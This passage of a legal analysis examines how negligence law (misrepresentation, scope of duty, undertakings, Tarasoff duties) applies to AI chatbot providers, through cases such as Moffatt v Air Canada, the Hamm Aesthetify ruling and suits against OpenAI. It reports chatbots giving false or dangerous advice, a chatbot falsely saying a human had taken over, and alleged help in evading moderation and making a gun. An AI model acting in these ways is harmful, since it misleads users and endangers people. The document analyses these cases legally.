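Negligent misrepresentation is probably the most useful exception to the economic loss rule for people who rely on chatbots, because chatbots mainly answer questions. But courts developed it for weighers, auditors, banks and surveyors, who usually know whom they are informing and why.

### Glanzer, Ultramares and section 552

In *Glanzer v Shepard* (1922), a merchant sold 905 bags of beans and asked a firm of public weighers to certify their weight to the buyers, who were paying by the pound. The certificate overstated the weight by nearly 12,000 pounds, and the buyers paid about $1,260 too much. They had no contract with the weighers, but New York's highest court let them recover the money. Cardozo reasoned that the weighers knew the buyers' use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction".

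Nine years later, in *Ultramares*, he refused to treat auditors the same way. Touche had certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was insolvent, and had supplied 32 copies of the certificate. The auditors knew the importer would show the copies to banks and other creditors, but not which ones or how much they would lend. Relying on the certificate, Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. The court held that the auditors owed Ultramares no duty in negligence, although it allowed a fraud claim to go to a jury.

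The Restatement (Second) of Torts drew a line between the two cases in section 552, which most American states follow in some form. A claimant has to show that:

- the defendant, in the course of its business, supplied false information to guide others in their business transactions
- it did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information
- the claimant belonged to a limited group whom the defendant meant to guide, or whom it knew the recipient meant to guide
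- the claimant used the information in the kind of transaction the defendant had in mind
- the claimant was justified in relying on it
- the claimant lost money as a result.

The defendant does not have to know the claimant's name. If an auditor knows that its client wants a certificate to get a bank loan, any bank that makes a similar loan may be able to sue. The Supreme Court of California adopted section 552 for claims against auditors in *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992), which matters because claimants have brought many of the suits against OpenAI in that state.

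### Hedley Byrne and Caparo

The English rule began with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to place orders for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower did not. Its bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller gave a favourable answer, marked "without responsibility". Easipower went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably trusts their skill and judgement. The agency still lost the case, because Heller had refused responsibility from the start.

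*Caparo* limited who may rely on such a statement. The Lords held that a company's annual audit exists so that shareholders can supervise the directors as a group, not to help an investor decide whether to buy shares. Lord Oliver said an adviser will usually owe a duty when the adviser knows, or can infer, that the information will reach the claimant or an identifiable class of people for a particular purpose, and that they will probably act on it without checking elsewhere.

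The two countries' rules lead to similar results from different starting points. Section 552 applies to anyone who "supplies" information in business. English judges ask who made the statement and whether that person took responsibility for it. Those questions are awkward when software wrote the words and nobody read them before they were sent.

### Who makes a chatbot's statement?

No English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes. In the UKJT's view, a claimant must show that a person or company made the statement, authorised it or adopted it.

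The UKJT expects that person to be the deployer in most cases. According to Slaughter and May, it reasons that a business represents the information and facilities on its website as authorised, so a court would probably attribute the answers of a chatbot there to the business. A&O Shearman reports that the developer of the model or the application is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the users. Someone reading an airline's help page likewise assumes that the airline is describing its refund policy, and may not know which company trained the model. The airline also knows the policy and can check the answers against it.

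The answer is less satisfactory for ChatGPT and similar products, whose developers deal directly with the public. The UKJT thinks a provider is less likely to be treated as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed the output. If courts accept that, the companies whose chatbots answer the most questions would often avoid this kind of claim by adding a notice.

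A claimant might get round the notice by suing over what the provider said or implied about the tool, instead of over the tool's answer. The UKJT accepts that such a provider may still make implied representations about how it developed and tested the tool, or how accurate it is. A company that advertises a tax assistant as reliable without testing it has itself made a careless statement. The claimant would then have to prove that the advertising affected the decision to trust the answer.

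American claimants can avoid much of this difficulty, because a company can supply information through a chatbot without anyone at the company believing or even reading it. California's 2025 statute AB 316 also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), these defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

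### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's misstatement comes from a small-claims body in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction on time. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

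In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since the airline did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

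Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The amount of damages is open to question because Rivers said he aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation, and in that position Moffatt would not have received the bereavement fare. The award is closer to what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been true, which is normally a remedy for breach of contract. Damages under Section 552 exclude the benefit of a bargain, so an American court might have awarded less.

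The decision binds no court. Rivers decided the case on documents alone, and an Air Canada employee argued it without filing the contract terms the airline relied on. Air Canada also gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether the chatbot used generative AI. In a message to a mailing list that week, the legal academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

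The strongest point in Moffatt v. Air Canada is that a company is responsible for what appears on its own website, and other courts will probably agree. The finding of carelessness is weaker as a precedent because the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, did not examine how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. If a deployer could produce records of careful testing, a judge would have to decide whether a reasonable company could have let the error through.

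### The German chatbot cases

A German court reached the same conclusion on attribution in May 2026, after a fuller analysis. Aesthetify, which offers minor cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. A user asked whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, though neither had completed any specialist training. In reply to follow-up questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

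The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm under the law against misleading commercial practices. Aesthetify argued that the system worked autonomously, and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on Aesthetify's own accurate web pages. The court held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct, because the company had decided to use the chatbot and could control how it communicated. It noted that after the association complained, the company had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court therefore did not treat the AI as a third party that the company had merely failed to supervise.

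The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if liability had depended on whether it took care. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether a doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question and the risk of a false answer, which it could have prevented before launch. That reasoning could be useful in a negligence claim, because deployers with a narrow business can predict the most important questions and test the answers. The court left open whether the result would change if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

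Nobody had to prove reliance or loss in that case. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000, and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. The judgment is against the doctors' company, although DLA Piper reported in June that the court had held the doctors liable. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

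Two weeks after the Hamm judgment, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google, which both develops and operates its AI, over false statements in the AI-generated summaries above its search results (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check the facts themselves. One of its reasons was that the summaries contained claims found in none of the sources, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

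In the United States, Google failed in July 2026 to end a defamation suit at an early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck had sued over false AI-generated statements. He and the German publishers complained about falsehoods concerning themselves, so their cases help to show whose words an AI's output counts as, but they do not decide when a user may rely on it.

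### Who may rely on the answer?

A chatbot's user looks more like the bean buyers in *Glanzer* than the lender in *Ultramares*. The lender relied on an auditor's certificate, which can pass through any number of hands. Even if a chatbot's provider has hundreds of millions of users, the chatbot writes each answer for one person, who has usually typed in the reason for asking.

The harder question is whether the provider knows what the answer is for. A company that sells a tax assistant knows that customers will use its answers in their tax returns. A user of a general chatbot might state an equally clear purpose, such as deciding whether to buy a particular flat, but the company's employees might never see the message. Lord Oliver's test also covers purposes that the adviser can infer. A claimant would argue that a company cannot plead ignorance of stated purposes if it built the system to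 respond to them. No court has decided whether a company knows a purpose that is recorded only in a conversation log.

American consumers face a further problem because section 552 refers to guidance in "business transactions". A court that reads those words strictly might exclude someone booking a flight to a funeral. Illinois has a narrower exception to its economic loss rule, for defendants in the business of supplying information to guide others in their business dealings. The exception does not cover information that merely accompanies the sale of something else, so it would probably not apply to a shop's chatbot, though it might apply to a paid market-research tool.

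People who receive the answer second-hand have a weaker claim. In *Playboy Club v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018), a London casino sought a bank reference for a gambler through an associated company, to protect his privacy. The bank carelessly gave a good reference, and the casino lost about £800,000 on the gambler's worthless cheques. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed the casino no duty because it did not know that the casino existed or that the reference was for gambling.

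By analogy, an investor who reads a report that someone else wrote with a chatbot has no claim against the chatbot's provider. The client of a lawyer who uses a legal research tool has a better argument, since the tool's developer knows that lawyers do research for clients. The developer could answer that the client relied on the lawyer and never saw the tool's output.

### Relying on a product that warns it makes mistakes

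Most chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. In English law, such a notice can defeat a claim by showing that the provider never accepted responsibility for the answer, as in *Hedley Byrne*, or by making the user's reliance unreasonable. Whether contract terms can exclude liability is a separate question.

English judges also consider how easily the claimant could have checked the statement. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a lender gave up its security over a business park after the borrower's solicitor wrongly told it in writing that the borrower was repaying the whole loan. The Supreme Court held that the solicitor was not liable because a sensible lender would have checked its own file. Air Canada might have cited that case, since the correct rule was one click away from the chatbot's answer. But a commercial lender is the party that knows its loan best, whereas a bereaved traveller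 has no reason to doubt what an airline says about its own fares.

The court in Hamm rejected the argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. It found that many consumers place special trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have given its customers a chatbot if it expected them to distrust it. By contrast, the Hangzhou court held that no user could reasonably rely on a chatbot's promise to pay compensation. But such a promise is a much stranger thing for a chatbot to produce than an answer about a doctor's training.

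A general warning is also hard to reconcile with advertising a product as an expert. Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, observes that it would be odd if a general disclaimer eliminated the duty of a human who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee. A court could reasonably treat a chatbot provider the same way if it charges for an expert product. As with warnings to radiologists, the notice would be more effective if it named a specific weakness, such as that the product's tax rules are current only to a certain date, and less effective if the advertising presented the product as a way to avoid checking.

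Whether it is reasonable to rely on an unverified AI answer may change over time. Reliance becomes harder to justify as more people learn that chatbots make things up, and easier to justify as the systems improve and professionals come to depend on them. A claimant will therefore need evidence of how people in the same position used such tools at the time.

### Losses outside the purpose of the advice

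A user who proves reliance may still not recover every loss that followed from it. Lord Hoffmann explained why in *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague* (1996) with the example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly tells him it is fit, so he goes on an expedition, where he is hurt in an accident that has nothing to do with his knee. He would have stayed at home if the doctor had advised him correctly, but the doctor is not liable for the injury because the advice concerned only the risk from the knee.

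The UK Supreme Court restated this rule in two judgments in 2021. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*, an auditor had wrongly advised that a method called hedge accounting would keep swings in the value of certain interest-rate contracts out of the society's accounts. The society bought many of the contracts. When the error came to light, the society no longer had enough regulatory capital and had to end the contracts at a cost of more than £32 million. The court held the auditor responsible for that cost because its advice was meant to establish whether the society could hold the contracts and still have enough capital. The court upheld a 50% reduction in damages for the society's own carelessness.

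In *Meadows v Khan*, a woman asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia. A doctor carelessly reassured her, and her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia. The parties agreed that the costs were £9 million for both conditions and £1.4 million for haemophilia alone. The court awarded £1.4 million because the consultation was about haemophilia.

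Both judgments use six questions to analyse a negligence claim:

1. Is this a kind of harm for which negligence law provides a remedy?
2. Which risks did the defendant have a duty to guard against?
3. Did the defendant breach that duty?
4. Did the breach in fact cause the loss?
5. Is the loss closely enough connected with the subject of the duty?
6. Is the loss too remote, or did something else cause it?

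Wong thinks the second question will be the hardest for chatbots, and that the answer will depend heavily on how the provider describes its product. A company that markets an "intelligent assistant" might be responsible for giving information and advice of the standard expected of a human secretary. He expects judges to consider all the relevant representations in light of their purpose, not only the provider's contract terms and fixed warnings. But he doesn't think a chatbot widens its provider's duty whenever it generates something resembling medical or legal advice, because users can manipulate chatbots into producing almost anything.

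Suppose a baker asks an AI accounting assistant whether a £20,000 oven qualifies for a £4,000 tax saving. The answer is yes, but this is wrong, and she buys an oven she would not otherwise have bought. Then demand for bread falls, and she sells the oven for £9,000. For simplicity, assume that the oven earned her nothing and that the developer owed her a duty of care and was careless.

20,000 − 9,000 = 11,000 pounds lost

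11,000 − 4,000 = 7,000 pounds lost even if the answer had been right

She could probably recover £4,000. The other £7,000 of her loss came from the market for bread, and she had asked only about tax. If she had paid a service to advise her on whether to invest, and it had carelessly recommended the oven, the whole £11,000 might fall within the purpose of the advice.

For a general-purpose assistant, the most workable approach is probably to infer an answer's purpose from the user's question. That would protect providers from unlimited liability without denying every claim. Under this approach, two users of the same product could recover quite different shares of similar losses, depending on how they phrased their questions.

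### False information that leads to injury

The limits on who may rely on information exist mainly to contain claims for financial loss, and American law relaxes them when false information causes physical injury. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm to someone who acts on it in reasonable reliance, and to others whom the defendant should expect that action to endanger. The defendant need not have given the information in a business transaction or to a limited group. A defendant can be negligent by failing to take reasonable care in checking the information or in communicating it.

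The Supreme Court of California relied on this section in *Randi W. v Muroc* (1997). A school administrator's former employers had written him glowing references that omitted accusations of sexual misconduct with pupils. A 13-year-old girl at his next school alleged that he had molested her. The court let her claim proceed past the pleading stage, although she had never seen the letters and the school, not she, had relied on them.

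A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI raises a similar question about a chatbot. Scott Winters sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that he asked ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure for months and that its answers dismissed his concerns. He says it advised him to rest in a recliner and told him his condition would warrant seeing a doctor only after eight to ten more episodes. He later suffered a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries usually caused by a blood clot from elsewhere in the body. Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* reports that he accuses the defendants of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation. No court has tested these allegations.

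In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over a drug overdose, alleging that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The family sued before the suit covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, which the article describes as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

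If Winters proves his account, section 311 fits it well. He acted on the answers himself, and the harm was physical. The alleged advice to keep still could have delayed treatment and also raised his risk of blood clots, which long periods of immobility make more likely. The tone of the answers would also be relevant, because section 311 covers carelessness in how information is communicated. Engadget reports an alleged message that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail", which a jury might see as encouraging a religious man to trust the answer.

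OpenAI will probably argue mainly that Winters's reliance was unreasonable. Its spokesperson, quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. Winters's lawyer replied that a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. Winters had more reason to see a doctor as his symptoms worsened over the months, but by his account ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

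The company could also cite *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the book and knew nothing about the two readers. OpenAI trained the system, which generated its answers in response to Winters's own symptoms.

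English law has no equivalent of section 311 and applies ordinary negligence. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a man with a head injury went to a hospital emergency department, where a receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours. In fact a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable. The receptionist had no medical training, but she could still take care not to mislead patients about the wait. The man's decision to leave was a foreseeable result of what she had told him.

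*Darnley* weakens the argument that a chatbot provider is not liable because its product is not a doctor. But the patient in that case had already booked in at the hospital, and the court relied on that relationship when it found a duty of care. A chatbot provider would dispute that answering a health question creates a comparable relationship.

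## When does a provider take on a duty by offering protection?

In *Darnley*, the patient went home because the hospital gave him a wrong answer. Many suits against AI companies also allege that the company saw someone in danger and did too little about it. Courts rarely give a remedy for a failure to help. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown commits no tort, even if he has a rope, unless he caused the danger, had a special relationship with the stranger or had undertaken to help.

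The lack of a general duty to rescue can have harsh results. In *Yania v Bigan* (1959), a widow alleged that a mine operator had taunted her husband into jumping into a water-filled trench and then let him drown. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected her claim because her husband, an adult in full possession of his faculties, had chosen to jump, and the operator had no legal duty to pull him out. An AI provider could cite the case against an adult user's family, but it would help much less if the user was a child or was suffering from delusions.

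### Failing to help and making matters worse

The leading English decision concerns a fatal crash on black ice in Buckinghamshire in March 2014. Before dawn, Martin Kendall skidded into a ditch, waved to warn passing drivers, and called the police. Officers put out a "slow" sign, swept up the debris and left, taking the sign with them. About twenty minutes later another driver skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both men. Tindall's widow argued that the police had made the road more dangerous, because Kendall would have kept warning drivers if the officers had not come.

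In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court accepted the claimant's legal principle but ended her claim before trial. The principle is that someone who deters or prevents another person from helping a victim makes the victim worse off and may owe them a duty of care, provided they knew or ought to have known that their conduct would have that effect. Nothing in the evidence suggested that the police officers knew what Kendall meant to do. The officers' poor efforts did not create a duty, because taking ineffective steps, or giving up on useful ones, is only a failure to help.

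To tell the two apart, the court compared what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997), a fire brigade was liable because its officer turned off a building's sprinklers and the building burned down. Another brigade was not liable when it could not find enough working hydrants to save a chapel, because the chapel would have burned even if the brigade had never come.

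Lord Hoffmann gave three reasons for the distinction in *Stovin v Wise* (1996). Making people help others restricts their freedom more than making them act carefully. It is also hard to say why one bystander should pay when many others could have helped, and an activity should normally bear the costs it causes. The point about other bystanders is weaker for a chatbot, since the provider may be the only party able to see the messages.

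Providers and claimants will disagree about whether a missing safeguard is an omission or part of a careless activity. The judges in *Tindall* used the example of a driver who forgets the handbrake. Forgetting it is part of the activity of driving, even though it looks like an omission, because the car would not have rolled downhill if nobody had driven it there. A claimant can say the same of a chatbot without a safeguard. If its messages deepened a user's despair, the missing safeguard was carelessness in running the chatbot. But if the user was already in danger and the chatbot merely failed to get help, the provider left the user no worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. The Raine family alleges both kinds of failure, and needs an undertaking or a special relationship only for the failure to get help.

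### Undertakings in American law

Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who undertakes to provide services that they should recognise as necessary for someone else's protection must perform them with reasonable care. If they are careless, they are liable for physical harm that results because the carelessness increased the risk or because the other person relied on the undertaking. Section 324A extends the rule to harm suffered by third parties, and covers a defendant who took over a duty that somebody else owed to the injured person.

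Sections 42 and 43 of the Restatement (Third) restate these rules. The knowledge requirement is met if the defendant knew or should have known that the service would reduce the risk. An increase in risk means an increase over the risk that existed without the undertaking. Reliance by someone other than the protected person can also count, such as a parent's reliance on a service that protects a child.

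A defendant can take on a duty without being paid. In *Nelson v Union Wire Rope* (1964), an insurer inspected a Florida building site free of charge, as part of a safety service it advertised. A hoist later fell with workers aboard. The Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, upheld an award against the insurer for inspecting carelessly.

California's courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Paz v State of California* (2000), a developer had agreed to install traffic lights at a junction but had not yet done so when a motorcyclist was hurt there. The state's Supreme Court held that the delay had not increased the risk, because the junction was as dangerous as before. In *Artiglio v Corning* (1998), the court held that Dow Chemical's research into the toxicity of silicone did not create a duty to women who later received silicone breast implants made by an affiliated company. The research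 had a limited purpose, and Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe. An AI company that tests whether its model helps people make weapons could similarly argue that it has not undertaken to detect users in crisis.

Florida recognizes such a duty more readily. In *Clay Electric v Johnson* (2003), a truck killed a 14-year-old boy who was walking to his school bus in the dark near a broken streetlight. The Florida Supreme Court held that the company responsible for maintaining the light owed him a duty of care. The House of Lords found no duty in *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), where a highway authority had painted "slow" on a road and let the marking wear away. In the Lords' view, the road had simply returned to its earlier condition.

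### What counts as assuming responsibility in England

*Hedley Byrne* concerned a bank's statement, and *Henderson v Merrett* (1995) extended the principle to services. The claimants, known as Names, were investors in the Lloyd's insurance market who had unlimited liability for the policies written on their behalf. After heavy losses, they sued the agents who had managed the underwriting. The House of Lords held that the agents had assumed responsibility by agreeing to manage the Names' affairs, and owed a duty of care even to Names with whom they had no contract. Unlike the American sections, which concern physical harm, *Henderson* covers pure economic loss.

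In physical harm cases, the UK Supreme Court describes an assumption of responsibility as an express or implied promise, by words or conduct, to take care to protect someone. Someone can also assume responsibility by accepting a role with recognised responsibilities, such as a doctor's. Claimants usually have to show that they relied on the promise.

Whether a provider takes on a duty can depend on its exact words, as two cases about emergency calls show. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2001), a woman having an asthma attack waited about 40 minutes for an ambulance while call handlers kept saying it would arrive within minutes. Someone would have driven her to hospital if the handlers had told the truth. She suffered brain damage, and the court held the ambulance service liable. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), Joanna Michael told police that her former partner had said he would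 come back to kill her. The handler said only that she would pass the call to the local force. That force gave the call too low a priority, and the man stabbed Michael to death. The Supreme Court held by five to two that the police had not promised to protect her.

Investigating a danger does not amount to a promise of protection either. In *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), a council had housed a family beside neighbours who abused and harassed two children for years. Social workers investigated and monitored the family. The Supreme Court held that the children and their mother could not be expected to rely on this work, and that the council had not assumed responsibility for protecting them. The court heard *HXA v Surrey* (2023) together with a claim against Wolverhampton council, which had looked after a disabled boy during respite stays. It held that this care did not make the council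 responsible for protecting him from his parents at home. The Surrey and Wolverhampton claims both failed without a trial.

*Poole* is probably the most useful English case for AI companies. Users may not know that a provider scans their conversations for signs of danger, so they cannot easily say that they relied on the scanning.

### What AI providers promise and do

Few courts have considered whether an AI provider's safety measures amount to an undertaking, so the following table applies the older cases by analogy to invented examples.

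| Measure | Facts that would support specific reliance | Probably only general policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | The provider tells a user that a trained person will ring, and the user waits for the call | The chatbot suggests a helpline |
| Parental controls | A parent turns on crisis alerts and stops checking the child's chats | The provider announces that controls are available |
| Age checks | The provider assures a school that it has blocked pupils' access to a companion chatbot | The terms of service set a minimum age |
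| Monitoring | The provider tells someone under threat that it has called the police | Staff review chats for breaches of company rules |
| Safety commitments | The provider promises a clinic that it will test a tool on the clinic's patients | The provider publishes its testing policy |

Parental alerts look most like the ambulance call. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said that trained staff would review signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account and contact the parents. It also said its safeguards were not foolproof, so a parent could not reasonably expect every crisis to trigger an alert. But a parent could still expect the staff to read the alerts and use the right phone number.

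A service that alerts parents to crises in their children's chats can make most families safer and still harm others, because it may miss crises that the parents would have noticed. Suppose parents who read the chats themselves would notice 40 of every 100 crises, but they stop reading once alerts are on, and the system catches 70.

100 − 70 = 30 crises missed

30 × 0.4 = 12 that a parent would have noticed

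These figures are invented and assume that the system is as likely to catch crises that parents would notice as those they wouldn't. The alerts help a net 30 more families, but 12 have lost a protection they used to have. If the provider carelessly missed those 12 crises, these families have the best claims, based on reliance in America and on the *Tindall* interference principle in England. The other 18 families that the system failed to alert would have missed the crisis anyway.

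Crisis messages usually just recommend help, which is closer to the call handler's words in *Michael* than to a promise, but some go further. CNN reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT had told Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could do that, it replied that it could not. His parents are suing OpenAI (Ayanian, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). That correction makes it hard to prove that he relied on the message. A user who believed such a message and waited for the human would have a much better claim, although the provider would cite the Hangzhou court's view that nobody could reasonably rely on a promise a chatbot had generated. That argument seems weak if the company wrote the message itself and set the system to display it in emergencies.

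In cases about websites, American courts have distinguished specific promises from general policies. In *Barnes v Yahoo* (2009), a woman asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted. A company director called her and promised to deal with it, but nothing happened for about two months. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her negligent-undertaking claim but not a claim based on the promise itself. It said a general monitoring policy would not have been enough to support the promise claim. In *Estate of Bride v Yolo* (2024), the same court let families pursue misrepresentation claims against an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others. Both rulings came at the pleading stage.

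Published safety frameworks are the weakest basis for an undertaking, since the injured person has rarely read them. British Columbia's complaint against OpenAI, for example, says the company "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe". To use this statement as an undertaking, the province would need to show that it changed someone's behaviour.

### Warning the victim

*Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known exception to the rule that nobody has to control or report a dangerous person. Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held, on the facts alleged, that a therapist who decides, or by professional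 standards should decide, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the therapist's special relationship with the patient, and the campus police owed no duty because they had no such relationship.

California later limited the duty. In *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he got out. The county released him and he killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because the boy had not threatened an identifiable victim. A 1985 statute similarly restricts therapists' liability.

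Unlike a therapist, a provider has not examined the user and does not claim to treat anyone. Scale is also a problem. If one in ten million of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reports were planning a killing, a detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 other users would flag 90 people planning a killing and about 90,000 who were not.

900,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 90 real threats

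900,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = about 90,000 false alarms

If companies had to report every flag, they would send the police after a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one. The argument for a duty is stronger once trained staff have read the messages and concluded that the danger is real, because the company's position is then closer to that of Poddar's psychologist.

### The Florida State University suits

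The widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting would test this in a state where an appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in a claim against a psychiatrist, *Boynton v Burglass* (1991). OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit in September 2026, arguing partly that it had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August. No ruling on duty has been reported in either case.

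Even if the court accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn, that would resolve only part of the widow's complaint. She also alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman, which is a claim that it made matters worse. In Florida, such claims fall under the broad "zone of risk" test that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*.

### The Tumbler Ridge claims

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of her messages, but she opened another. The victims' suits allege that the company was negligent in not telling the police (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The litigation has grown to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

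The province filed its own suit in San Francisco in September. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended reporting the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. It also alleges that "[o]ne telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." No court has tested these allegations.

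OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. It also denies any duty to warn like a psychotherapist's, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on a court filing made public on 7 December. OpenAI says in the filing that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to obtain. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

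*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Corley has ruled that most of the conversations should be public. There are no reports that she has ruled on the duty of care.

On the facts alleged, an undertaking will be difficult to prove. Banning the account did not obviously make the town less safe than if OpenAI had never reviewed the account. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge is said to have relied on the company's reviewers or known about them. OpenAI did announce that it might report imminent threats of serious harm to the police, but only in August 2025, two months after the ban. The plaintiffs have a better chance with *Tarasoff*, if they can show that the messages pointed to identifiable victims, or with evidence that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar. IT之家 cites a *Mother Jones* report that the chatbot had advised her on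 avoiding OpenAI's moderation and making a 3D-printed gun.

If British Columbia's law applies, the plaintiffs will have to deal with *Childs v Desormeaux* (2006), in which a guest drove away drunk from a party and injured a teenager. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty, but said that people who create or control a risk, or invite others into it, may have to act. The choice of law could also affect whether the plaintiffs can use the published letter in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's Apology Act stops claimants from using an apology to prove fault, and the American federal rules of evidence have no equivalent.

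### Creating a source of danger

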